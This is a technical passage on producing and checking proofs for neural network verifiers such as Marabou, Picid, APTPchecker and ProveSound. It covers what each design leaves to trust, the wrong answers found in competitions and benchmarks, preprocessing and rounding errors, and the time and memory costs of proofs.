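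Nothing in the proof justifies the assumption itself, so it belongs to the trusted base. In the example, the assumption is false at one point. It joins the phases with an exclusive "or", which requires exactly one of them to hold, but when $b$ is exactly 0, $f$ and $a$ are 0 too, and both phases hold. The steps in the example are still sound because they use only the weaker fact that at least one phase holds. A step that relied on the phases excluding each other could discard a real violation at which some neuron's input is exactly 0.

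A hole is a proof step that contains a clause but no justification. Picid writes one, using Alethe's `hole` rule, wherever a Farkas vector fails Marabou's own test. Holes were rare in the tests, and the checker can still confirm every other step. Until an external solver confirms the unproved clause, the user must trust Marabou's answer for that part of the search.

#### What Carcara leaves to trust

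Isac and colleagues checked their proofs with Carcara, an independent program that reads Alethe proofs and uses exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara's code, so in this respect it gives weaker assurance than the Imandra checker. But it handles proofs with ReLU lemmas, and the tests included networks with up to 1,024 neurons. Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover with a small trusted core, can also check Alethe proofs, but the evaluation did not use it.

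The Alethe file omits some of the reasoning. As in Marabou, the proof starts after preprocessing, and Picid produces no proof for queries that preprocessing settles. Picid also cannot yet handle a violation condition that joins several alternatives with "or". The digit classifiers in the tests have nine such alternatives per property, so the queries were each split into nine. Each part has its own proof, but no proof shows that the nine parts make up the original query.

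### Activation pattern trees

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), chose a format that records only the splits. Their proofs list the combination of phases at each leaf. For the running example, the main part would be:

```
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

The rest of the file declares the variables and repeats the input range and the violation condition. It contains no multipliers or weights. The checker reads the weights from the original network file, so the check does not rely on the verifier's preprocessing being correct.

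Many verifiers split on neurons, so the format suits several of them. The authors added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. The checker, APTPchecker, works as follows:

1. It confirms that the tree is well formed, with both phases present at every split.
2. It encodes the network, the input range and the violation condition as a mixed-integer program.
3. For each leaf, it adds the leaf's phases and uses Gurobi to decide whether a solution exists.
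4. If any leaf has a solution, it returns "uncertified". If none does, it returns "certified".

A leaf normally fixes only some of the neurons. In the paper's small example, one leaf fixes a single neuron and covers eight activation patterns. The other unstable neurons keep their 0-or-1 variables, so Gurobi may have to run its own search inside the leaf.

#### The correctness argument

The abstract of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes the checking algorithm as proven correct. The argument is that the mixed-integer program represents the network exactly and the leaves together cover every activation pattern, so any violating input would satisfy the constraints of some leaf. If every leaf is infeasible, no violating input exists.

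The argument assumes that the solver is correct. The authors note that proof checkers commonly rely on a few external tools, and they suggest running several solvers as a safeguard. Gurobi is a large commercial program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so trusting it is a much stronger assumption than trusting a few multiplications.

The encoding is also exact only if its bounds are valid. In the version of the running example where $y$ may lie in $[0, 0.5]$, the correct answer is SAT. If a bug in the checker set the upper bound of $b_1$ to 0.5, the encoding would require $f_1 \le 0.5$, although $f_1 \ge b_1 \ge 1$. Every leaf would be infeasible, and the checker would certify a false UNSAT answer.

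*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* tests its checker with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths. According to the appendix, removing the optimisations first cut the checker from 800 lines to about 100, and a simple numerical condition replaced Gurobi's answer. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths before it reached its time limit. This supports the claim that the main loop returns "certified" only when all leaves pass, but the test does not cover the encoding, the bounds or the solver.

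With this algorithm, any complete tree is also a valid proof if the query is really UNSAT. Even a tree without splits would be valid, but Gurobi would then have to solve the whole query. The checker uses the tree to divide the work and relies on Gurobi for the evidence for each leaf.

#### The experiments

The test set contained 400 robustness queries, all UNSAT, on 16 image classifiers with 64 to 3,920 neurons. Each tool had 1,000 seconds to solve a query, write the proof and check it.

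| Verifier and checker | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 of 200 | 177 of 200 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 70 |

These figures compare pairs of tools. NeuralSAT solves such queries faster than Marabou does, so the table says little about the checkers alone.

In their conference slides, Duong and colleagues compare the two checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had solved. APTPchecker took 9 seconds on average and 38 at most, while Marabou's checker took 204 on average and 785 at most. The medians were close, at 3 and 4 seconds. The slides label the means as medians and the medians as means. This must be an error, because a median of 204 seconds would put the mean above 100, and the slides list it as 4.

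Surprisingly, solving optimisation problems took less time than checking multipliers. This is probably partly because APTPchecker does not visit every leaf. Once it finds a leaf infeasible, it tries the parent node, and if the parent is infeasible too, it skips the other child. It also processes leaves in parallel, and it identifies stable neurons before checking the leaves. Identifying stable neurons alone raised the number of problems solved by 36%, skipping leaves alone raised it by 5%, and the two together raised it by 46%.

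NeuralSAT's best configuration produced proof trees with 95 leaves on average and about 600 unstable neurons left in each problem. α,β-CROWN's best configuration produced trees with 230 leaves on average and about 410 unstable neurons left in each problem. APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs, depending on the configuration.

### Detailed proofs or coarse ones

Marabou's proofs are more detailed than activation pattern trees. For an ACAS Xu query with auxiliary variables, a Farkas vector in a Marabou proof has roughly 600 entries, while a tree leaf below 15 splits is a list of 15 phases. A program can check the vector in one pass over the equations, but to check the leaf it has to solve a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of remaining unstable neurons.

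Coarse proofs are easier to add to an existing verifier, because any tool that splits on neurons already has the necessary information. Writing out an exact justification for each leaf would take much more work in a GPU tool based on bound propagation. Isac and colleagues expected NeuralSAT to be faster than Picid for this reason, but technical problems prevented them from running its proof production.

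Detailed proofs remove the need for a solver in the checker, but Marabou's and Picid's begin after preprocessing, so the user must still trust that step. Activation pattern trees start from the original network, but they require the user to trust Gurobi and a second calculation of bounds. The better format depends on which of these components is more likely to contain an error, which the experiments above do not measure.

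A further step could turn a coarse proof into a detailed one. An exact solver could process each leaf and write out the multipliers, although this takes time and may require more splits. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes going further and justifying the bound tightening as well. To prove that a set of inequalities $Av \le b$ implies $c^T v \le \tau$, the verifier supplies multipliers $y$ with

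$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^T A = c^T, \qquad y^T b \le \tau$$

In the running example, adding $-x_1 \le -2$, $x_2 \le 1$ and $x_1 - x_2 - b_1 \le 0$ gives $-b_1 \le -1$, so $b_1$ is at least 1 and the first neuron is always active. A checker could confirm this in exact fractions. If preprocessing produced such records, it could be left out of the trusted base. Gokavarapu also shows that a contradiction among inequalities in $d$ variables never needs more than $d + 1$ nonzero multipliers, which limits the size of each record. The proposal is theoretical, with small worked examples.

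### Proving a bounding method sound for all queries

The designs so far produce evidence for one query at a time. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a bounding method is sound for every network within certain size limits. Its tool, ProveSound, reads a description of the method in a small language named ConstraintFlow. The description contains a rule for each operation, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU.

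ProveSound checks each rule separately. It creates symbols for the neurons that the rule uses and for their bounds, and assumes that the old bounds are valid. It then uses Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to test whether the new bounds must be valid too. For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the question is whether

$$\max(b, 0) \le \frac{u(b - l)}{u - l} \quad \text{whenever } l < 0 < u \text{ and } l \le b \le u$$

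This always holds. If a programmer forgot the $-l$ in the numerator, then with $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ the line would give 0.5 at $b = 1$, where the true output is 1, so the wrong rule has a counterexample. If every rule is sound, applying the rules layer by layer is also sound, for any number of layers.

The size limits apply to the width of a layer and the length of the expressions in the bounds. Singh and colleagues tested rules for weighted sums with limits of up to 8,192 neurons per layer, and rules for max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values, with up to 10 inputs. Their tests covered seven existing methods, including DeepPoly and CROWN. For five less common activation functions, Z3 needed between 0.2 and 5.3 seconds per rule, and it found randomly inserted bugs in under a second. The evaluation excludes smooth functions such as the sigmoid because checking their rules may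 be undecidable.

Using a proved method adds no computation per query. However, the proof covers the method's ConstraintFlow description, not the large libraries that people run, such as auto_LiRPA and ERAN. These libraries can contain indexing errors, unsound shortcuts or bugs in GPU code even when the description is correct. The proof also assumes exact real numbers and does not cover the case splits or the final answer. Accepting any particular UNSAT answer therefore still requires trusting the whole running verifier.

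In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to bring together the description of a network and the code that runs it. They define networks and bounding rules in Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. A separate tool can compute the bounds, and a checker in Lean then repeats each step on the same network representation that Lean executes.

On 30 queries about a digit classifier, checks in Lean established 6 properties, while an external tool without such a check established 13. Even those 6 depend on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which the checker used for speed when recomputing the bounds and which Lean's logical core cannot reason about. George and colleagues list this arithmetic as an assumption, along with GPU code. They also provide a model of 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, but one stage of refining a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds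 with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python code. A Python script also converts the network files before Lean reads them.

### The designs compared

In every row, the user also has to trust that the stated property is the intended one.

| Design | Format | Arithmetic | Who checks | What is trusted | Largest networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own checker | Proof tree with Farkas vectors and lemmas | Floating-point | C++ program | The checker's code and rounding, Marabou's preprocessing | 300 neurons in the first evaluation |
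| Imandra checker | The same tree, tested without lemmas | Exact | Program proved sound in Imandra | Imandra, the code that reads the proof, Marabou's preprocessing | 137 neurons |
| Picid | Alethe | Exact | Carcara | Carcara's code, the ReLU assumptions, any holes, preprocessing | 1,024 neurons |
| Activation pattern trees | Phases at each leaf | Floating-point | Python program with Gurobi | Gurobi, the checker's encoding and bounds | 3,920 neurons |
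| TorchLean | Bounds for each operation | Floating-point in the digit test | Program in Lean | Lean, the floating-point arithmetic, the file conversion | Digit classifier, size not stated |
| ProveSound | No proof per query | Exact | Z3, once per rule | Z3, ProveSound and the whole running verifier | No specific network; layers of up to 8,192 neurons |

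## Which errors a checked proof catches and which it misses

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers because of rounding, bugs or unsound shortcuts. A checked proof catches such an error only if it covers the part of the run where the error happens.

### Rounding errors as a line of attack

In 2021, two groups showed that rounding alone can make a verifier's result wrong. Zombori and colleagues built networks whose weights differed so much in size that a leading complete verifier reported them as robust when they were not. Jia and Rinard searched near the edge of a range that a verifier had reported as safe and found inputs there that the network misclassified when run.

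Both attacks rely on the limited precision of floating-point numbers. Just above $10^{16}$, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so a computer cannot represent $10^{16} + 1$ and rounds it to $10^{16}$. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the steps:

$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0, \qquad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1$$

If a neuron adds these three numbers, a verifier may compute 0 where the running network computes 1. The verifier has then analyzed a different function from the one the network computes. Ordinary networks have far smaller weights and errors, but a small error can still matter when an output is very close to the limit the property sets.

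### Wrong answers in the competition

VNN-COMP runs many tools on the same queries, which reveals contradictory answers. For the 2025 main track, Kaulen and colleagues count in two ways each tool's answers that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. In the strict count, a counterexample is valid only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers rerun it. The second count allows an error of up to $10^{-6}$.

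| Tool | Strict count | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum, a verifier for ReLU networks, had none in either count. CORA is a MATLAB toolbox that computes sets of possible outputs.

The tolerance matters because a wrong UNSAT answer is detected only when another tool supplies a valid counterexample. If the counterexample fails the strict rule, the UNSAT answer isn't counted as wrong. The strict count of wrong answers is clearly too low. On one image benchmark with 200 queries, α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 violations and NNV for 190 UNSAT answers under the strict rule. These add up to 219, so the two tools got credit for opposite answers on at least 19 queries. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's answers count as wrong.

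The total of 495 overstates the number of ordinary bugs, because 437 of the cases come from SobolBox, whose developer describes its sampling method as unsound. The other four tools had 58. NNV can also use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, although the report does not list the benchmarks on which it did so. NeuralSAT had 17 cases against 2,425 correct answers, a rate of about 0.7%.

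Ladner and colleagues counted 94 such results for NeuralSAT in 2026. These results came from the same version of its code, so the increase is probably due to new queries or changed rules, not new bugs.

### Tests with known answers

A wrong UNSAT answer can go unnoticed when no tool finds a counterexample. Several benchmarks avoid this by using queries built to have known answers.

**SAT ReLU**, by Edoardo Manino, turns logic puzzles into networks. It starts from 100 random formulas with between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables, half of them satisfiable and half not. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and a second output is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. One way to build the second output is to use

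$$x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

for each input. This is 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and positive in between. The query is SAT exactly when the formula is. In the results of Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 queries correctly. SobolBox had 33 wrong or unsupported answers. The other three tools left many queries open but had none wrong.

**SoundnessBench**, by the α,β-CROWN team, contains only queries with a violation. Its designers hid the violating inputs so that standard attacks, which follow the gradient of the network's output, have difficulty finding them. Any UNSAT answer is therefore wrong. Three tools gave answers to the 50 queries:

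| Tool | Violation found | Wrong UNSAT | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 32 |

The strict count treats all 30 wrong answers as correct, although the benchmark's description rules this out. With the tolerance, these answers make up more than half of the 58 cases above. α,β-CROWN's perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems because its own team designed the benchmark. The other two tools' wrong answers are harder to dismiss because the networks use only simple, widely supported layers.

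Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built 225 queries whose correct answer is UNSAT. One of their constructions begins with a layer that is constant on the input range. For an input $x$ between 2 and 3, such a layer can compute

$$t + \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 3)$$

This equals $t$ everywhere in the range, so the rest of the network receives a single input however many layers follow. Another construction uses the difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.5)$, which is never negative. If $s$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a lower limit of −0.5. Finding the true limit of 0 takes more work. The designers can make the query harder by adding more such pairs.

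Five verifiers had 600 seconds for each query:

| Verifier | UNSAT (correct) | SAT (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The 8 wrong answers are about 1% of the 773 definite answers. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances. For some queries, they used an optimisation solver to compute the largest input range on which the network is robust, then set the query's range to 99.9% of that size. Several verifiers reported violations on these queries.

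Some of the labels are less certain than "provably robust" suggests. For 31 queries, the label depends on that solver's result. For another 22, on networks with polynomial activation functions, a numerical search from 50 random starting points found no violation, which is good evidence but not a proof. Mathematical arguments support the other 172 labels.

Every query in this test is UNSAT, so all the errors in it are false SAT answers, which a user can often expose by running the reported input through the network. The test cannot reveal false UNSAT answers, the kind that proofs protect against. The team found one such error, in a preprocessing step, when they tried queries with violations.

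### Errors in the search and the arithmetic

Proofs protect well against mistakes made after preprocessing, such as a missing half of a case split or a Farkas vector made invalid by rounding.

Picid's evaluation is the broadest test of this so far. Isac and colleagues used four benchmarks: ACAS Xu, digit classifiers with 512 or 1,024 neurons (MNIST_FC), text classifiers (SAFENLP) and networks that certify the safety of controllers (CERSYVE). The counts below are for Picid on a single core. The last column is the number of UNSAT answers minus the proofs counted in the three columns before it.

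| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Valid proofs | Proofs with holes | Invalid proofs | No checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 98 | 97 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CERSYVE | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SAFENLP | 249 | 203 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| MNIST_FC | 212 | 204 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 568 | 510 | 3 | 1 | 54 |

Isac and colleagues report that Picid generated valid proofs in more than 99.9% of cases, but in their table only 510 of the 514 checked proofs were valid, or 99.2%. Counting proofs with holes as valid raises this only to 99.8%. The rate for the parallel version is also 99.2% (516 of 520). They do not explain the 99.9% figure.

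For a user who wants evidence for every UNSAT answer, the more relevant share is 510 out of 568, or 90%. Most of the difference comes from the 54 answers without a checked proof rather than faulty proofs.

The failures were concentrated in CERSYVE, which has only 20 queries and networks of at most 198 neurons, so even small networks can evidently be numerically difficult. Two of its queries, for which only Picid returned UNSAT, produced invalid proofs, one of them only in the parallel version. Since the faulty vectors did not become holes, they presumably passed Marabou's own floating-point test and failed only in Carcara's exact arithmetic.

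On one other CERSYVE query, Picid returned UNSAT although a violation exists. Marabou on its own returned SAT. Picid's proof had holes at the parts of the search that Picid may have solved incorrectly.

In the changed version of the running example, where $y$ may lie in $[0, 0.5]$, the input (2, 0) is a violation, with the first neuron active and the second inactive. Suppose rounding errors lead the verifier to wrongly find a contradiction for this combination of phases. No valid Farkas vector exists, because the linear program has a solution. The verifier's vector therefore fails the test, and the proof has a hole where it should justify ruling out this combination.

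The other combinations really are contradictory, so their steps pass the check. This leaves a proof of UNSAT with one unproved clause, and the violating input lies in the region that clause rules out. An exact solver would find the input by solving one small linear program over that region.

A user who accepted proofs with gaps because every other step passed would have accepted Picid's wrong answer on the CERSYVE query. The 2022 experiment on ACAS Xu might have made this seem safe, since all 77 rejected leaves turned out to be UNSAT.

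### Errors before the proof begins

Of the 54 missing proofs, 46 are for SAFENLP and 8 are for MNIST_FC. The same subtraction gives the same counts for Picid's parallel version and for plain Marabou, even though the three methods answered different numbers of queries. The missing proofs are probably for queries that preprocessing settled, since Picid writes no proof for those.

Preprocessing is also a gap for queries that do have a proof. Because it runs before proof production starts, both in the 2022 system of Isac and colleagues and in Picid, the proof concerns the rewritten query. To draw a conclusion about the original query, a user needs one more fact:

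$$\text{original query is SAT} \implies \text{rewritten query is SAT}$$

If preprocessing keeps every solution of the original query, a proof that the rewritten query is UNSAT shows that the original is UNSAT too. Errors that remove solutions are dangerous because they can make the rewritten query UNSAT when the original is satisfiable. If preprocessing accidentally adds solutions, the verifier may report a false violation, which the user can discover by running the network, or it may fail to reach an answer.

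Each of Marabou's preprocessing passes can go wrong in this way. In the changed running example, the violating input (2, 0) gives $b_1 = f_1 = 2$, $b_2 = -4$, $f_2 = y = 0$, $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 4$:

| Pass | Why a correct pass keeps every solution | An error that loses this one |
|---|---|---|
| Adding auxiliary variables | Setting $a_j = f_j - b_j$ extends any solution | Requiring $a_2 \le 0$ |
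| Propagating bounds | Every solution satisfies the new bound | Deriving $b_1 \le 0.5$ |
| Removing linear ReLU constraints | The neuron is stable, and the pass keeps the equation for its phase | Treating the second neuron as active |
| Merging and eliminating variables | The variables are equal or constant in every solution | Replacing $y$ by the constant 0.25 |

The third error can produce a perfectly valid proof. If the second neuron were always active, the pass would merge $f_2$ and $y$ with $b_2$, leaving the equations $x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0$ and $-2b_1 - b_2 = 0$, with $b_2$ between 0 and 0.5. The vector $(-2, 1)$ combines them into

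$$-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2$$

Its largest value is $-4 + 2 - 0 = -2$, so the rewritten query has no solution, and the checker correctly accepts the vector. But the user's original query has a violation, so the answer is wrong for that query. The result is worse if the preprocessing pass detects the contradiction itself, because the user then gets the same wrong answer without a proof.

Troxell and colleagues found a real case in one open-source verifier. A robustness property can usually be violated in several ways. For example, an image of the digit 3 violates it if the network gives any of the other nine digits a higher score. The correct answer is UNSAT only if all nine alternatives are impossible. However, the verifier had a preprocessing routine, based on mixed-integer programming, that returned only the result for the last alternative it checked. If the network could mistake the 3 for a 0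 but not for a 9, the routine could wrongly report UNSAT.

The error appeared only when the routine was switched on and the last alternative was infeasible but an earlier one was feasible. The paper withholds the verifier's name for anonymous review. The verifier's developers accepted a fix that combines the results correctly.

A proof would have exposed this bug only if the checker had read the original property and required evidence for all nine alternatives. Picid's nine separate proofs for each digit-classifier property would not have been enough, because a script that made the same mistake when combining the results would produce the same false answer from a valid proof.

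One remedy is to record the preprocessing steps in the proof, as the two-lemma proof of the running example does for bound propagation. Another is to check the proof against the original network file, as Duong and colleagues' checker does.

### A second proof for the simplification

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a more general repair. It is meant for verifiers that replace a network $f$ with a smaller, less precise network $\hat f$, a step known as abstraction. The complete proof has two parts:

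1. If the query about $\hat f$ is UNSAT, then the query about $f$ is UNSAT.
2. The query about $\hat f$ is UNSAT.

Together, the two parts imply that the query about $f$ is UNSAT. An existing tool such as Marabou can supply the second part. The paper's new work is in the first part, which uses CORA's method of merging neurons.

CORA computes bounds for the neurons in a layer and groups neurons with similar bounds. It then deletes the group and adds an interval to the next layer that contains everything the deleted neurons could have contributed. In the paper's example, three neurons with outputs in $[0, 0]$, $[0, 0]$ and $[0.09, 0.11]$ feed an output neuron with weights 1, 1 and −5. Their total contribution lies in

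$$1 \cdot [0, 0] + 1 \cdot [0, 0] - 5 \cdot [0.09, 0.11] = [-0.55, -0.45]$$

The smaller network no longer has one output per input. It has a set of possible outputs, and this set has to contain the true one. The proof establishes this one layer at a time:

$$f(x) \in \hat f_0(x) \subseteq \hat f_1(x) \subseteq \dots \subseteq \hat f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the input range}$$

Here $\hat f_0$ is the original network with intervals of width zero, and each later network simplifies one more layer. If no output in the set $\hat f(x)$ is a violation for any $x$, then $f(x)$ cannot be one either. The checker receives the original query and the final smaller network, reconstructs the networks in between, and repeats the interval calculations. It need not decide which neurons to merge, and it could use exact arithmetic.

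In the running example, the first neuron's output lies in $[1, 4]$ and its weight is −2. Deleting the neuron leaves the second neuron with an input somewhere in $[-8, -2]$. The first part of the proof consists of the bounds $[1, 4]$ and the multiplication by −2. The second part is the inference that $y$ cannot reach 0.25, because a ReLU with a negative input outputs 0.

The paper's own example contains a slip that illustrates the value of the first part. When it encodes the smaller network for Marabou, it does not use the interval $[-0.55, -0.45]$ for the deleted neurons. Instead it uses $[-0.05, 0.45]$, which it had calculated as bounds on the whole output. The two remaining neurons have outputs in $[0.18, 0.22]$ and $[1.4, 2]$, with weights −5 and 1. With the wrong interval, the output would be at least

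$$-5 \cdot 0.22 + 1.4 - 0.05 = 0.25$$

But the original network outputs 0.2 when all four inputs are 1. The encoding excludes this output, so an UNSAT answer based on it could be false even if the Marabou proof is valid. A checker that compared Marabou's query with the interval in the first part of the proof would detect the mismatch.

The proposed procedure first runs a verifier on the smaller network without producing a proof, so any verifier can do this run, including fast tools that cannot produce proofs. If the answer is UNSAT, the procedure generates both parts of the proof. If the verifier finds a violation that does not occur in the original network, the procedure makes the abstraction more precise and tries again.

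The paper presents a design and leaves implementation and measurements to future work. The design also leaves some preprocessing outside the proof, because Marabou still preprocesses the smaller network's query before its proof begins. The same two-part rule could cover Marabou's Preprocessor, with the rewritten query in place of the smaller network, but someone would have to write a proof rule for each pass.

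### From the proved network to the running one

The user wants to know about a program that runs on a particular machine, but even a complete proof covers only a mathematical network over the real numbers.

A verifier first reads the network from a file, usually in the standard format ONNX. If it reads the weight −2 in the running example as 2, then $y$ is at least 2 on the whole input range, and the changed query with $y$ in $[0, 0.5]$ becomes UNSAT. The proof is valid for the misread network. A checker that receives its query from the verifier repeats the mistake, but one with its own file reader may find it.

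Running both versions on a few inputs would also expose an error this large, since at (2, 0) the real network outputs 0 and the misread one outputs 4. Kaulen and colleagues found that for some tools and queries in 2025, the output recorded with a counterexample was missing or differed from what the standard runtime computed. This is some evidence that such comparisons are useful, although Kaulen and colleagues do not separate differences caused by reading errors from those caused by rounding.

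Rounding remains a problem even if every program reads the file correctly. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. In practice, then, the same network file can produce different functions on different machines. Exact arithmetic in the checker does not solve this, because the checker reasons about the network over the real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Inputs like those Jia and Rinard found can therefore exist even if the verifier's answer is correct for the real-number network.

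A safety margin can bridge the difference. Let $\tilde f$ be the program that runs, and suppose that its output never differs from the real-number output by more than $\eta$:

$$|\tilde f(x) - f(x)| \le \eta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the input range}$$

It is then enough to prove the property for a violation range widened by $\eta$ on both sides. With $\eta = 0.01$, the example's range $[0.25, 0.5]$ becomes $[0.24, 0.51]$. The real-number output is always 0, so the wider query is still UNSAT and the result also holds for the running program. Finding a reliable $\eta$ is difficult, and the right value depends on the hardware, the number format and the order of the additions. Marabou's and Picid's proofs do not provide one.

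The margin also doesn't help with properties that barely hold. For the queries that Troxell and colleagues set to 99.9% of the largest robust range, even a small $\eta$ could make the wider query SAT.

Finally, the user may have specified the wrong property. The running example's query covers outputs between 0.25 and 0.5. If the user is worried about any output above 0.25, a proof for this query does not rule out an output of 3. Tools share a standard language for writing such properties, VNN-LIB. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 in December 2025 on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list. VNN-LIB helps tools read a property in the same way, but it gives them no way to check whether the user chose the right one.

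The CERSYVE networks in Picid's benchmarks contain a model of the system under control, including how its state changes from one moment to the next. A proof about such a network does not check this model against the physical system, so it applies to that system only as far as the model is accurate.

The SAFENLP benchmark has two chatbot classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the network under verification then classifies. To set the input range, the benchmark's designers reworded a sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. A valid proof guarantees the right class for every point in the box, but it does not cover the language model or a new rewording that falls outside the box.

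## What proofs cost in time and memory

A verifier that produces proofs runs more slowly, because it has to record its reasoning, and needs more memory. The finished proof takes up space, and checking it takes time. The user also has to switch off some of the features that make the verifier fast, because they cannot yet produce proofs.

### The 5.7% overhead and its baseline

Overhead is the extra time or memory a task takes when a feature is added. It depends on the baseline, which is the tool, version and settings used without the feature. In 2022, Isac and colleagues measured an average time overhead of 5.7% for proof production in Marabou on ACAS Xu.

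The baseline Marabou in that experiment ran below full speed because the bound-tightening methods that the proofs could not yet cover were switched off. The 5.7% therefore includes only the bookkeeping, such as updating the Farkas vectors whenever simplex changes its equations.

The overhead of recording a proof can be much smaller than the slowdown a user sees. In an invented example, a query takes 100 seconds with every feature on and 300 seconds without the unsupported ones. Recording the proof adds 5.7%, for a total of 317 seconds, so a user who switches from the full tool to the proof-producing one waits 3.2 times as long. The 2022 paper reports no run with all features on, so the real gap is unknown.

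Some of these features are still missing. The 2025 paper on proof minimisation by Isac and colleagues lists support for abstract interpretation as future work. This family of methods includes DeepPoly, which Marabou uses by default to bound neurons. Supporting it is hard because the proof would have to justify the linear bounds that replace each ReLU. Picid does not use such methods either. In a comparison by Isac and colleagues, NeuralSAT, which does use them, solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, while Picid solved 155 on 16 cores. Missing features explain only part of this difference, because the tools also differ in other ways.

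The proof format adds its own overhead. A 2026 revision of the PICID paper, whose counts differ slightly from those of the earlier version, compares Marabou's native proofs with proofs in the standard Alethe format. These are average solving times for UNSAT queries that every method solved:

| Benchmark | Native proofs | Alethe proofs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 366 s | 522 s | 1.43 |
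| CERSYVE | 104 s | 174 s | 1.67 |
| SAFENLP | 60 s | 94 s | 1.56 |
| MNIST_FC | 290 s | 343 s | 1.18 |

Isac and colleagues attribute the extra time to writing the file and converting the vectors. They report slowdowns of 1.18 to 1.6 times, but the CERSYVE ratio in their table is slightly above 1.6. The baseline already produces proofs, so this overhead comes on top of the overhead of native proof production. If the 5.7% overhead from 2022 still held on ACAS Xu, solving with both overheads would take about 1.5 times as long as solving without proofs.

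Recording proofs also slows down queries that turn out to be SAT. The answer isn't known in advance, so the verifier builds part of a proof and discards it when it finds a violation. The procedure in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* avoids this by first running a verifier without proofs and producing a proof only after an UNSAT answer, but UNSAT queries then need two searches. If recording makes solving 40% slower, running twice saves time only when UNSAT queries take less than about 29% of the solving time. The limit is higher if the run without proofs can use faster features.

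### Where the memory goes

The vectors that justify the current bounds take up a fixed amount of memory, about 9 MB for an ACAS Xu query. But the proof keeps growing, because every lemma and nearly every leaf stores its own vector. In the minimisation study, the average ACAS Xu proof had about 302,000 vectors. Each vector has roughly 600 entries of eight bytes, so together they would fill 1.4 GB if the verifier stored every entry.

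That average covers only queries that every version of the tool could solve. Of all 180 queries, 57 ran out of memory with a 16 GB limit, and none reached the five-hour time limit. With a 2 GB limit, 272 of the 1,080 SAFENLP queries ran out of memory, and only 13 ran out of time.

The obvious remedy is therefore to store fewer vectors. A proof needs a contradiction for every leaf, so it has to keep all the leaves, but it can omit many of the lemmas.

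### Tracing which lemmas a contradiction uses

Isac and colleagues find the unnecessary lemmas by working backwards from each leaf:

1. Combine the equations with the leaf's Farkas vector, which gives a coefficient for each variable.
2. For each positive coefficient, look up where the variable's upper bound came from. For each negative coefficient, look up the lower bound.
3. If a lemma supplied the bound, mark that lemma as needed and repeat the procedure on the lemma's own vector, considering only lemmas with lower numbers.
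4. Once the search has finished the part of the tree where a lemma applies, delete the lemma if it has no mark.

The verifier traces each leaf as soon as it reaches a contradiction, so it can free memory during the search. A flag on each lemma shows whether the procedure has already analyzed it, which prevents repeated work when many vectors use the same lemma.

In the running example, the proof without splits has the lemmas $f_1 \ge 1$ and $f_2 \le 0$. Suppose the verifier has also derived $a_1 \le 0$, because the first neuron is always active. The final vector produces $f_2 - y$, using the lemma $f_2 \le 0$ and the bound $y \ge 0.25$ from the query. The vector for $f_2 \le 0$ uses $f_1 \ge 1$, and the vector for $f_1 \ge 1$ uses only the input ranges. None of these vectors uses $a_1 \le 0$, so the verifier deletes it.

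### Dropping lemmas that the proof can spare

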